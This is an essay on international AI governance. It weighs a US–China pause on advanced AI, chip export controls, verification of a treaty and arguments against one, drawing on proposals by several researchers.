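A country that slows its rival can pause for longer before the rival catches up. Suppose the US leads China by six months and then pauses. China catches up in six months at its current pace, but needs a year if a shortage of chips halves that pace. In December 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and new data centres, together with an end to sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

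Export controls don't need China's consent, and the US already has them. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in foreign data centres. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. Yet Chinese models have come close to the best American ones despite the controls, so a shortage of chips might not delay China much.

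The controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. They add to the suspicion among Chinese commentators that Americans who call for a slowdown want to contain China. A chip shortage also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy from Nvidia while it tries to build that industry. If it succeeds, the US will lose much of its power to slow China, and inspectors will have more factories to watch.

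Barnett would focus on the machines that make chips. He recommends that governments sell them only to countries likely to accept inspections later, which would keep production in a few places. He also prefers small buyers to rent computing power, so that the chips stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. Renting to Chinese developers would have the same advantage but would help them train better models, so the US government restricted it.

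The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, and a country could end those restrictions by joining. The US has made China no comparable offer on chips. If the US promised to relax its export controls once China accepted verified limits on AI training, the controls could give China a reason to agree. China would have to trust that promise, and Congress would have to accept that Chinese companies would get better chips.

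### The case against a treaty

A state might cheat by stockpiling chips before the agreement began or hiding them at military sites. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. Scher and colleagues would also leave most chips in use, so a government that openly abandoned the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips might delay this restart by a decade or more, but would end most of the benefits of existing AI.

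Barnett wants the US and China to build trust by exchanging information about their capabilities. If they did this before agreeing on limits, they might find they were nearly level and take fewer precautions, as teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

A treaty could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues propose starting with an executive council of only the US and China, because a small group can change the rules quickly. Other countries' voters would have little say over limits on their own researchers, and an authoritarian government could use the monitoring of scientists against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but much weaker if it is decades away or impossible.

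A halt lasting decades would also lead to more deaths if better AI could have found new medicines. The proposal exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues set the computing limits low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, so governments might still give up many useful systems that would have been harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the fear of sabotage instead of a treaty. They want clear warnings before any attack, and data centres that are far from cities and open enough for rivals to judge what is happening inside. Their approach would need much of the same information as a treaty, and a mistaken judgment could start a war.

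Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, accept that governments weren't ready for a full agreement and propose starting with measures that build confidence. Barnett similarly proposes first locating existing chips, fitting new ones with location trackers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures wouldn't slow AI, so a country could begin without falling behind, and they would make a later agreement easier to verify.
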